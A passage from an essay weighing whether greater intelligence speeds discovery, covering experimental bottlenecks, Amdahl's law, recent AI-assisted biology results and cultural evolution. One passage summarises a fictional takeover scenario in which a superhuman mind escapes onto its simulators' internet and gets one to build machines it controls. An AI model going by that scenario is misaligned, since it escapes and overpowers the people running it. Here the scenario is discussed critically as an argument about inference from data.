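A computer can test one of AlphaEvolve's programs as soon as the language model has written it. Particle physicists have to wait much longer. The sceptic's first example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes protons together. It can run only so many experiments a day, and its sensors and hard disks can gather and store only so much data. Building more colliders would require more rare metals, and so more mines and factories. The laboratory in the niobium example faces a second delay, because if the experiment fails, it has to wait until next month for the money to buy more niobium.

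The real history of the LHC supports the sceptic better than the imaginary shipment does. Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle in 1964, but nobody could confirm that it existed until 2012, after thousands of people had built the collider. Thinking about the theory could not have replaced the machine. But thinking does affect how much physicists learn from each run. Protons collide up to about a billion times a second in each of the two largest detectors. That is far too many collisions to store, so software keeps roughly a thousand a second. With better rules for choosing which to keep, physicists learn more from the same amount of storage.

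### Amdahl's law

One of the essay's readers compared the sceptic's argument to Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a calculation only so far. Let $x$ be the share of a project's time that thinking can't speed up, and let $s$ be the factor by which the thinking itself gets faster. Then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{x + \frac{1-x}{s}}$$

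The speed-up never exceeds $1/x$, however large $s$ becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and experiments take up 80 of them. If the thinking took no time, the project would take 80 weeks, a speed-up of 1.25. If experiments took up only 20 weeks, the speed-up would be 5. (The reader wrote the limit as $1/(1-x)$, which swaps these two results.) Most of the gain also comes early. In the second project, thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 3.6, and thinking a thousand times as fast gives 4.98.

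The size of $x$ is therefore crucial. The sceptic estimates it from company budgets, noting that firms that profit from science spend far more on laboratory workers, sales and trials than on people who build tools for thinking. But budgets don't show how much of that spending companies could avoid by choosing better. Drug companies pay for many trials of drugs that fail, and a more accurate screening test would spare them some of those trials.

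### Doing fewer experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the physical work stays the same. If better thinking also divides the physical work by some number $k$, the formula becomes

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\frac{x}{k} + \frac{1-x}{s}}$$

If a researcher needed no time to think and only a tenth of the experiments, the project with 80 weeks of experiments would take 8 weeks. It would be 12.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times if all the experiments were still needed.

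In some problems, choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. If a row of 1,024 lamps is wired so that one faulty lamp turns them all off, a technician who tests them one by one will need about 512 tests on average to find it. A technician who tests half the remaining lamps at a time will rule out 512 with the first test and 256 with the second, and will find the faulty one with the tenth. If each test takes an hour, the first technician needs about 512 hours and the second needs 10.

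Ten is also the minimum, because a test with two possible results can't be counted on to rule out more than half of the possibilities. Halving works only if one test can cover many lamps. If the technician has to unscrew each lamp and test it separately, she will need about 512 hours however clever she is, unless she has some clue about which lamps fail most often.

Most research is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a billion explanations are equally likely. A scientist whose experiments each eliminate half of the remaining explanations needs about 30 experiments to find the right one, while a scientist whose experiments each eliminate a quarter needs about 72. Better design cuts the number of experiments by more than half, but the remaining 30 still take time.

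Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world gradually, argue that the need for real experience limits how fast AI can develop. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the limit must come from how inefficiently the machines use data. This is a good reply about driving, although teenagers have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, and they are taught by someone who can drive. Drug researchers have no such teacher, because nobody yet knows whether an untested drug damages the liver.

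### How much can a mind learn from a few observations?

In the short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case of learning from little data. The average person in the story would have an IQ of 140 on our scale. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits one binary digit per second. They stop after about seven weeks, having sent 4.2 million digits, or roughly half a megabyte, and the next instalment arrives ten years later. By then, scientists have two leading theories. One is that the digits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional world, and the other is that they describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under fixed rules. The second instalment fits the five-dimensional picture, and the scientists learn more about how objects move in that world from the third.

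The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures running humanity as a simulation. The humans learn the creatures' psychology, get onto their internet and pay one of them to mix some vials, which produces tiny machines that the humans control. This feels like half a billion years to the humans and three days to the creatures. The humans in the story represent a superhuman AI, and the creatures represent us.

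Yudkowsky also claims that in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames are the fewest that can show that the apple is speeding up, since two show only how far it has moved. The blogger titotal examined this claim in a separate essay, and a reader objected that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down and asked which theory anyone would use to program a simulation of the apple.

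The film can't show whether Newton's theory or general relativity is right either. Their predictions for an apple falling on Earth differ by at most about one part in a billion, and a webcam picture, which is only about a thousand pixels high, is too coarse to show the difference. A superintelligence might still think of general relativity, but mostly through mathematics it could have done without the film. To test the theory, it would need other observations, such as the slow shift in Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight near the Sun.

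*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, also criticises stories in which a superintelligence makes impossible inferences from almost no data. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. One binary digit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the possibilities, and it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that people are so far from this limit that it hardly matters.

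He may be right about that, but the story assumes data that contain a lot of information. The message is repetitive and has no errors that matter, the world it shows has simple laws, and its senders later try to teach the humans their language. A blood sample from a patient with an unexplained disease has none of these advantages. The humans also rely on the creatures' experiments. They read the creatures' physics papers and learn more from the results than the creatures did, but they still need a laboratory and someone to mix the vials. The story makes a good case that a better mind could learn much more from existing data, but a weak case that it could do without new data.

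### Have more scientists brought more progress?

The sceptic also points to the history of physics. In the early twentieth century, nearly all theoretical physicists came from a few hundred thousand fairly rich European and American men. Today billions of people can try to become scientists, and hundreds of times as many work as scientists. If a lack of intelligence were holding physics back, the sceptic argues, this growth should have caused an explosion of discoveries. Instead physics has been relatively stagnant for 70 years, and most of the exceptions came from large, expensive experiments.

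Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured something similar in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They calculated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. The economist Matt Clancy discusses further evidence that improvements take more and more research in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, and the blog Nintil cites a follow-up that extended the result beyond the United States.

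These numbers depend on what counts as steady progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work, questions why a constant percentage increase should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's density meant adding a few thousand transistors in 1971, but about two million times as many 42 years later. With 18 times as many researchers, each one was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. Both measures are valid, but an 18-fold fall in productivity sounds much less alarming beside the second.

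Having more researchers also doesn't mean having more intelligence. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on a new laboratory counts as extra researchers. Their figures therefore can't show whether thinking or equipment was in short supply.

Second, adding people of the same ability is like comparing more pumps without judging them any better. In the pump model, going from 100 options to 1,800, also an 18-fold increase, raises the expected gain by only about 36 per cent, while improving the accuracy of judgement from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it by 80 per cent. The real gain from adding people may be even smaller, because 1,800 physicists who learned from the same textbooks will often have the same ideas.

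The third reason is that the problems have changed. General relativity has already been discovered, and the remaining discoveries are probably harder on average. To measure the value of intelligence, we would have to compare better and worse thinkers on the same problem at the same time.

The figures show diminishing returns to research as a whole, as the bottleneck claim predicts, but they also count against the uselessness claim. Bloom and colleagues treat progress as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. So by this measure, if chip companies had kept the research staff of the early 1970s, chip density would now be growing by about 2 per cent a year instead of more than 35.

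### Why industry did not begin in Rome or Athens

Human brains have hardly changed since antiquity, so the sceptic asks why the industrial revolution did not happen in ancient Rome or Athens. The sceptic answers that people first had to become numerous and rich enough to trade instead of fighting, and to spare resources for more than survival. The essay wrongly places the change in medieval England and Prussia. Britain industrialised in the eighteenth century, long after the invention of printing and the scientific revolution.

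Economic historians explain Britain's industrialisation in several ways. Robert Allen points to high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with coal-burning machines. Early steam engines used so much coal that most of them pumped water out of coal mines. Joel Mokyr emphasises a culture in which scientists and craftsmen exchanged ideas and expected knowledge to be useful. Douglass North and others stress secure property and limits on the king's power. Knowledge had also accumulated. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated only in the previous century.

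Any of these answers means that intelligence was not enough, but it could still have been important. If Romans and Britons were equally intelligent, comparing them can't show how much intelligence matters, just as comparing two fields with the same rainfall can't show how much crops need rain. Allen's explanation even depends on inventors who could work out how to use cheap coal once doing so was profitable.

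### Amodei's limiting factors

An essay from 2024 asks directly how much extra intelligence would help. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of AI systems, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to direct laboratory work. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little. An air force with plenty of pilots but no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way what would run short if intelligence were abundant. He lists five factors:

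- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
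- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments can delay a technology that already works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs some energy for every bit it erases.

Amodei therefore agrees with the sceptic about the LHC, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, biologists might develop a test on cells to answer a question that now requires live animals.

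His main example is biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He gives three reasons: the same few people often make several of these discoveries, many come from small projects that nobody thought promising, and many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

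These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. Someone who has made one great discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second one more likely. A lack of data also contributed to CRISPR's long delay. Researchers recognised CRISPR as a defence against viruses in 2005, when they found pieces of viral DNA in it using DNA databases that barely existed in the 1980s. Amodei also runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI to scientists.

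If experiments take up 80 per cent of a project's time, Amdahl's formula implies that even with instant thinking, researchers would have to cut the experiments to an eighth of their length to reach Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up. Amodei relies partly on running many projects at once, which would produce more discoveries a year without speeding up any single project, but would require many more laboratories. He thinks 100 years of progress in a single year is very unlikely, because some experiments have to follow others.

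Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the same question into an economic model. They divide production into a physical part $P$, such as a cook, and an intelligence part $I$, such as a recipe. In simplified form, total output is

$$Y = \left(a P^{\rho} + (1-a) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of the physical part, and $\rho$ sets how easily one part can replace the other. Economists usually express that ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$. If the elasticity is below 1, physical and intelligence inputs are complements, and more intelligence eventually stops helping unless physical production grows too.

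Suppose $a$ is one half, and both parts start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's, and unlimited intelligence can only double output. With an elasticity of 0.7, it can multiply output by about 5, and at 1 or above there is no limit. The disagreement between cautious economists and excited AI researchers could result from a fairly small difference in this one number. Kording and Marinescu assume complements, but they borrow their elasticity from studies of labour and machinery in manufacturing, so their figure is a guess when applied to intelligence. They also note that technology may turn physical tasks into intelligence tasks, which would raise the elasticity. The Wright brothers did something like this when they replaced full-size gliders with small models and calculation.

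### Faster discovery since 2025

AI systems have recently made some parts of research much faster, such as designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that this used to take months per target. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described runs in which its AI model Claude worked on all the targets at once for 48 hours. Claude could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout, so the speed came partly from hardware.

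Automated laboratories also speed up the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robots, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. It found one that lowered the cost by 40 per cent. The robots could test thousands of mixtures side by side, but the work took six rounds because the model needed the results of each round to plan the next.

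A discovery announced in September 2026 needed no new experiments at first. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists, found a group of enzymes associated with repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). One of them spotted the repeats by eye, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

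Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already made essentially the same viral DNA finding and had shared it with Claude while using Claude for their work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he claims his unpublished doctoral research described the pattern first. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Hunt reports that Mestre thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

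On either account, somebody found something new in data that other biologists already had, so the dispute matters more for how much credit Claude deserves than for the value of thinking in biology. The finding supports Amodei's view that discoveries can still be made from existing knowledge. But as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out will probably take laboratory work.

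### Faster testing

The difference between discovery and testing is clearest in drug development. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on that target. Insilico says going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Trials in people began in 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of the first trial in patients in 2025.

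That trial gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the group with the highest daily dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. This is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and a larger trial has to show whether the benefit is real and lasts. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy's blog, no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by August 2026.

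Better thinking can still shorten trials if it finds drugs that work very well, because they can be tested on fewer patients. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each, where $d$ is the drug's average benefit in standard deviations. A drug with a benefit of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and one with a benefit of 0.8 needs about 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so better drugs would get through them faster.

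But rare side effects are just as hard to find when a treatment has a large benefit. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the harm appears only after five years, they have to wait five years or find an earlier warning sign that reliably predicts it.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much longer it can take to test a vaccine than to design it. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Testing it took most of the rest of the year. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and of the 196 who fell ill with Covid-19, 185 had received the placebo. So few cases were enough to show that the vaccine worked only because it worked so well. Companies also saved time by overlapping stages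 of testing normally run one after another, and by manufacturing doses before they knew the result. This better planning removed much of the waiting between stages, though the volunteers' immune systems took as long as usual to respond.

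## Whether humans succeeded through intelligence or through shared culture

Most of the evidence so far compares people with other people or with machines. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares people with other animals, in a passage that one of the sceptic's critics on LessWrong quoted at length. Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of only 120, as if intelligence had little to do with success. He argues that the executive's social skills also come from the brain, and that chimpanzees do not become chief executives or professors.

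People invented guns and money, and mice have neither, so the power of guns and money doesn't show that intelligence is weak. Early humans had no great claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a scale of intelligence and leaves the rest of the scale empty.

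Fire, clothes and farming are good evidence against both the uselessness claim and the contest claim, since people can keep warm in winter without anyone else losing. But Yudkowsky counts as intelligence everything that human brains can do and mouse brains can't, including language, imitation and tact, whereas the sceptic counts only conceptual thinking. The comparison with mice shows that these abilities are enormously useful together, but not which of them made humans successful. It also doesn't show how much a mind more intelligent than ours would gain.

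The sceptic answered that intelligence fills one niche among many. Bears do well because they are strong, eat almost anything and can go a long time without food, but a bear three times as big might do no better. The sceptic argued that if no better version of a trait exists, evolution has probably already pushed the trait to its limit. The sceptic added that cockroaches and various grasses will probably outlast humanity, so they do better if the goal is to survive.

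Survival is only one of the problems people want to solve, so the sceptic may be right about the cockroaches without showing that intelligence is unhelpful for the others. The argument about bears also depends on the assumption that larger brains have had time to evolve and have proved useless. Human brains grew to about three times the size of other apes' brains within a few million years, and they may have stopped growing for reasons such as the difficulty of giving birth. People can also have uses for abilities that never evolved, such as flying faster than sound, which no bird can do.

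### What large brains cost and what they bring

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), lists other disadvantages, including a pelvis that has to let a large head through and a greater risk of injury at birth and in falls. Given these disadvantages, natural selection would probably have shrunk the brain if it had brought no benefit.

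Few species have evolved large brains, which suggests that for most animals the extra thinking isn't worth the food it takes. An antelope that thought of a spear couldn't make or throw one with its hooves. Pinker thinks our ancestors gained more than other animals from extra intelligence because they already had hands that could grip, walked on two legs, ate some meat and lived in groups. If so, how much an animal gains from intelligence depends heavily on its body and way of life.

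Birds offer a more direct test, because people have released hundreds of species in places where they had never lived. In 2005, the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed 645 such introductions of 195 species. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, after allowing for differences such as the effort put into each introduction. These species also tended to invent more new ways of feeding.

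Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, used a larger sample of 247 species and 12,269 introductions. They scored each species' inventiveness by counting reports in ornithology journals of birds that ate a new food or found food in a new way. Their model predicts that 57 per cent of introductions of a species with a score of zero will succeed, and that each extra point adds 7 percentage points. Only the number of birds released had a stronger effect, and new techniques mattered more than new foods. However, the score partly depends on how closely birdwatchers follow a species.

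The link with brain size is less certain. Wang and Liu found almost no correlation (−0.05) between brain size and innovation in the 144 species for which they had brain measurements. By contrast, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports tests on 203 birds from 15 species. The species that were better at getting at hidden food had larger brains and invented more techniques in the wild, but tests of learning and self-control showed no such link. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* found no sign that parrots with relatively large brains establish themselves more often in the United States, though its quick analysis did not account for how many birds people had released.

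Even where large brains help, they may have evolved for another reason. According to Birding Wire, Fristoe and Botero found that birds with larger brains coped better in seasonal, unpredictable places, although large brains had often evolved in stable ones.

The bird studies are correlational, and the effects are moderate. Still, they count against the uselessness claim in a way that human history can't. Birds don't build up technology over generations, so if an inventive sparrow does well on a new continent, accumulated technology can't explain its success.

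### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Humans live in a wider range of habitats than any other land vertebrate. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) attributes this to cultural evolution, the improvement of tools and practices over generations through copying, variation and selection. Most explanations start from human intelligence, but the paper argues that no individual is nearly intelligent enough to work out how to live in even one of these habitats.

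They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average −25 to −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no suitable wood for a long bow, so they strengthened short bows with a web of sinew. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a bit of down over its breathing hole and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

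Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. In *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd notes that all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island in 1903. He and his crew survived two winters there, and he learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs.

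Boyd and colleagues also mention Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. The Yandruwandha people, who lived well in the area, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. After Burke drove the Yandruwandha away, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but probably left out the preparation steps that keep nardoo from destroying vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King joined the Yandruwandha and survived. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other expeditions whose members couldn't hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had lived for centuries.

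These cases aren't clean experiments. Franklin's men were sick, possibly poisoned by lead from their food tins, and 129 people in one place need far more seals than a small Inuit camp. Looking only at lost explorers also leaves out those who succeeded.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, though its members remembered that such things had existed. They couldn't hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in nearby streams, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their numbers rose.

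But Franklin's men were about as intelligent as the Netsilik, so comparing the two groups can't show how much intelligence matters. The same is true of comparing Romans with Britons. Amundsen learned to live in the Arctic within two winters, whereas a chimpanzee raised by the Netsilik would never have learned to build a snow house. Success depended on both intelligence and culture, and it can't be divided into a share from each, any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and its height.

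### Why copying is not enough

Some supporters of the intelligence account see culture as a way to share the work of thinking, because once one person has worked something out, everyone else can copy it. Boyd and colleagues point out that such copying need not make a population better off.

Suppose the right hunting method is worth 10 units of food, and working it out costs 3, so a person who does so ends up with 7. A copier pays nothing but may copy a method that no longer works. If $q$ is the chance that the copied method is still right, the copier can expect $10q$ units. While copiers are rare, $q$ is high and copying pays, so it spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, fewer people check what works now, and $q$ falls. Copying stops spreading when

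$$10q = 10 - 3$$

At that point $q$ is 0.7 and everyone gets 7 units, the same as if nobody had ever copied. If conditions change in one generation out of ten and people copy at random from the previous generation, copiers make up about 74 per cent of the population by then.

Culture makes a population better off only if it also improves what people copy. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: people think for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, they make small improvements to what they inherit, or they copy whoever seems most successful. Someone who copies the best hunter's bow may also copy its colour, which does no harm.

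Copying the successful is search and selection, and the pump model shows that it can produce large gains. Suppose each young hunter copies the most impressive of ten bows, with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ between how impressive a bow looks and how good it is. The average bow then improves by 0.77 $s$ in one generation, where $s$ is the spread in bow quality. If small errors and experiments keep $s$ the same, five generations gain 3.85 $s$, as much as a perfect judge gains by choosing once among 10,000 designs.

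Copying also loses quality, because most beginners make a worse bow than the one they copy. If copying lowers quality by 0.5 $s$ per generation, a group with ten bow-makers to copy still gains 0.27 $s$ overall, but a group with only three loses 0.08 $s$, and its bows slowly get worse. This might explain why technology became simpler in Tasmania after the island's people lost contact with mainland Australia. With better judgement ($r = 0.7$), the small group would gain 0.09 $s$ per generation. In this model, better thinking and more people can each make up for a lack of the other.

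The modern kayak keel came from both thought and luck. In the 1820s, Inuit hunters in West Greenland couldn't shoot from a kayak because it veered off course when they put down the paddle to aim. A respected hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made bad copies and, embarrassed by them, fixed them underwater to hide them, where they turned out to work much better. Over the next 50 years, hunters refined these plates into the modern keel.

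### Children compared with apes

If humans are simply cleverer than apes, young children should outdo apes on all kinds of mental tasks, but if humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, children should outdo them mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The 16 tasks took each participant three to five hours. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses.

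| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, such as following a hidden reward | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

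The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. But a third of the social score comes from one task with three trials, in which the participant watched someone solve a problem and then tried to solve it. Without that task, the children's lead on social tasks shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but their results on individual tasks differed widely. Children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using a rattling sound to work out which cup held a reward. On the fourth, only 23 per cent of children used a stick to pull in a reward, compared with 74 per cent of chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

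The tie was between children and chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it doesn't mean that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about objects. Herrmann and colleagues believe that children pull ahead later mainly because they absorb knowledge from their culture, but children's brains also keep developing, and nobody can ethically raise children without a culture to find out which matters more. Social skill can't be the whole explanation either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet have not developed technology.

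### Reasoning, language and cooperation together

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain the human mind. He thought people who lived by foraging had no use for a brain capable of law, science and chess, and concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker answers that foragers need to reason a great deal.

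Pinker builds on a proposal by the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Most food comes from plants and animals with defences such as speed, armour or poison, and predators normally evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way to remove the poison within one lifetime, so their prey has no time to evolve a new defence.

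He gives the example of a hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters noticed insects around the entrance to an armadillo's burrow, filled the burrow with smoke and blocked the other exits. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine into the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. He then broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the surface to measure the distance, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt. The men had inherited some of these methods and improvised others.

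In Pinker's account, know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. A hunter who can talk can teach a method or trade it for a favour, and people who cooperate have more reason to talk. The same abilities then proved useful for abstract problems, because people can treat ideas like objects, saying that prices rise or that an argument has force. If Pinker is right, chess is a by-product of abilities that evolved to solve other problems, which is nearly the reverse of the sceptic's view. His account of how abstract thought arose is still a hypothesis, but he suggests that researchers could test it by looking for signs of natural selection in human genes.

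The two camps are closer than their labels imply. Pinker's account includes learning from others, and Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible thinking is important. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes our ape ancestor as already highly intelligent. *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins* (Whiten and Erdal) calls the cognitive niche a compelling but insufficient explanation, and adds mind-reading, egalitarianism and cultural transmission.

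### If culture did most of the work

Barak and Edelman conclude from the importance of culture that individual intelligence has not limited human achievement since people developed language. In their view, Newton surpassed Archimedes because he lived later and could build on the work of more people, rather than because he was cleverer. They compare this to computing, where even a very simple machine can run any program once it passes a certain threshold, and after that only the resources of the whole system matter.

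Newton needed his predecessors' work, but thousands of his contemporaries could read the same books, and very few made comparable discoveries. The analogy with computing is about what a machine can do eventually, and two machines that can run the same programs may differ a millionfold in speed. A group of slower thinkers might eventually have found Newton's laws, but speed matters for problems such as developing a medicine, which people usually want within their lifetime.

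Culture is also a search for solutions, spread over many people and generations. In an online debate about how people solve problems, one writer argued that even a whole society, treated as a single thinker, improves too quickly to be only trying things at random and copying what works. The catalyst search at BASF supports this, since a few correct ideas saved the chemists centuries of testing. But cultural evolution can produce good methods that nobody understands, and a person who trusts only their own reasoning may abandon them.

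Much of the evidence that each side cites fits both accounts. Pinker reports that men in foraging societies eat more than they bring in until they are 18 and peak as hunters at 32. This shows that hunting takes years to learn, but not whether men spend those years copying others or working things out themselves. The spread of humans across the world and the size of their brains also fit both accounts, because a large brain can store inherited knowledge as well as produce new ideas. Even the results from children and apes fit Pinker's account, because it includes social skill.

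Evidence about what people understand is more useful. If tools and customs spread because people see why they work, their users should usually be able to explain them. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women from eating fish likely to contain toxins. The women follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, so the taboos can't depend on a shared explanation. But perhaps someone long ago noticed which fish made women ill, and only the rule survived. The experiment with the rolling wheel had a similar result, but it used a much easier problem.

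Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human tools were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited intelligence and no cultural learning. Brains reached roughly modern size long before complex tools appeared, so a large brain was not enough. Evidence for the role of intelligence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. They had no full language to copy, so the ability to build one must come largely from the human mind, though they needed one another to do it.

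Researchers could go further by giving groups of stronger and weaker reasoners a problem harder than the wheel, and letting some groups pass on everything they learn and others very little. If culture alone explains success, the stronger reasoners should lose their advantage as more knowledge is passed down. If culture and intelligence each strengthen the other's effect, the advantage should grow.

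## Whether intelligence brings income, office and power

The sceptic thinks power has very little to do with intelligence, even among people who share a culture. When a king picks the ablest of his ten sons as heir, the sceptic argues, people notice that the heir is clever but overlook that he was one of only ten candidates, which may have mattered far more. The sceptic gives India's castes and Italy's old rich families as extreme cases, and regards the United States as more open. The sceptic also claims that on Wall Street, someone 20 per cent better at trading than anybody else would still lose to a Goldman Sachs trader with billions to invest, inside information and influence over regulators.

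We can use the pump model to roughly estimate what the king loses by considering only his sons. The best of ten people picked at random is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 million is about 5.7 above it. Brothers resemble one another, so the best of ten brothers may be only about 1.1 standard deviations above the family's average. A small pool therefore reduces the effect of intelligence, but doesn't remove it. A king who ignored ability altogether would gain nothing, and an heir with a million superiors among 100 million subjects is still in the top 1 per cent.

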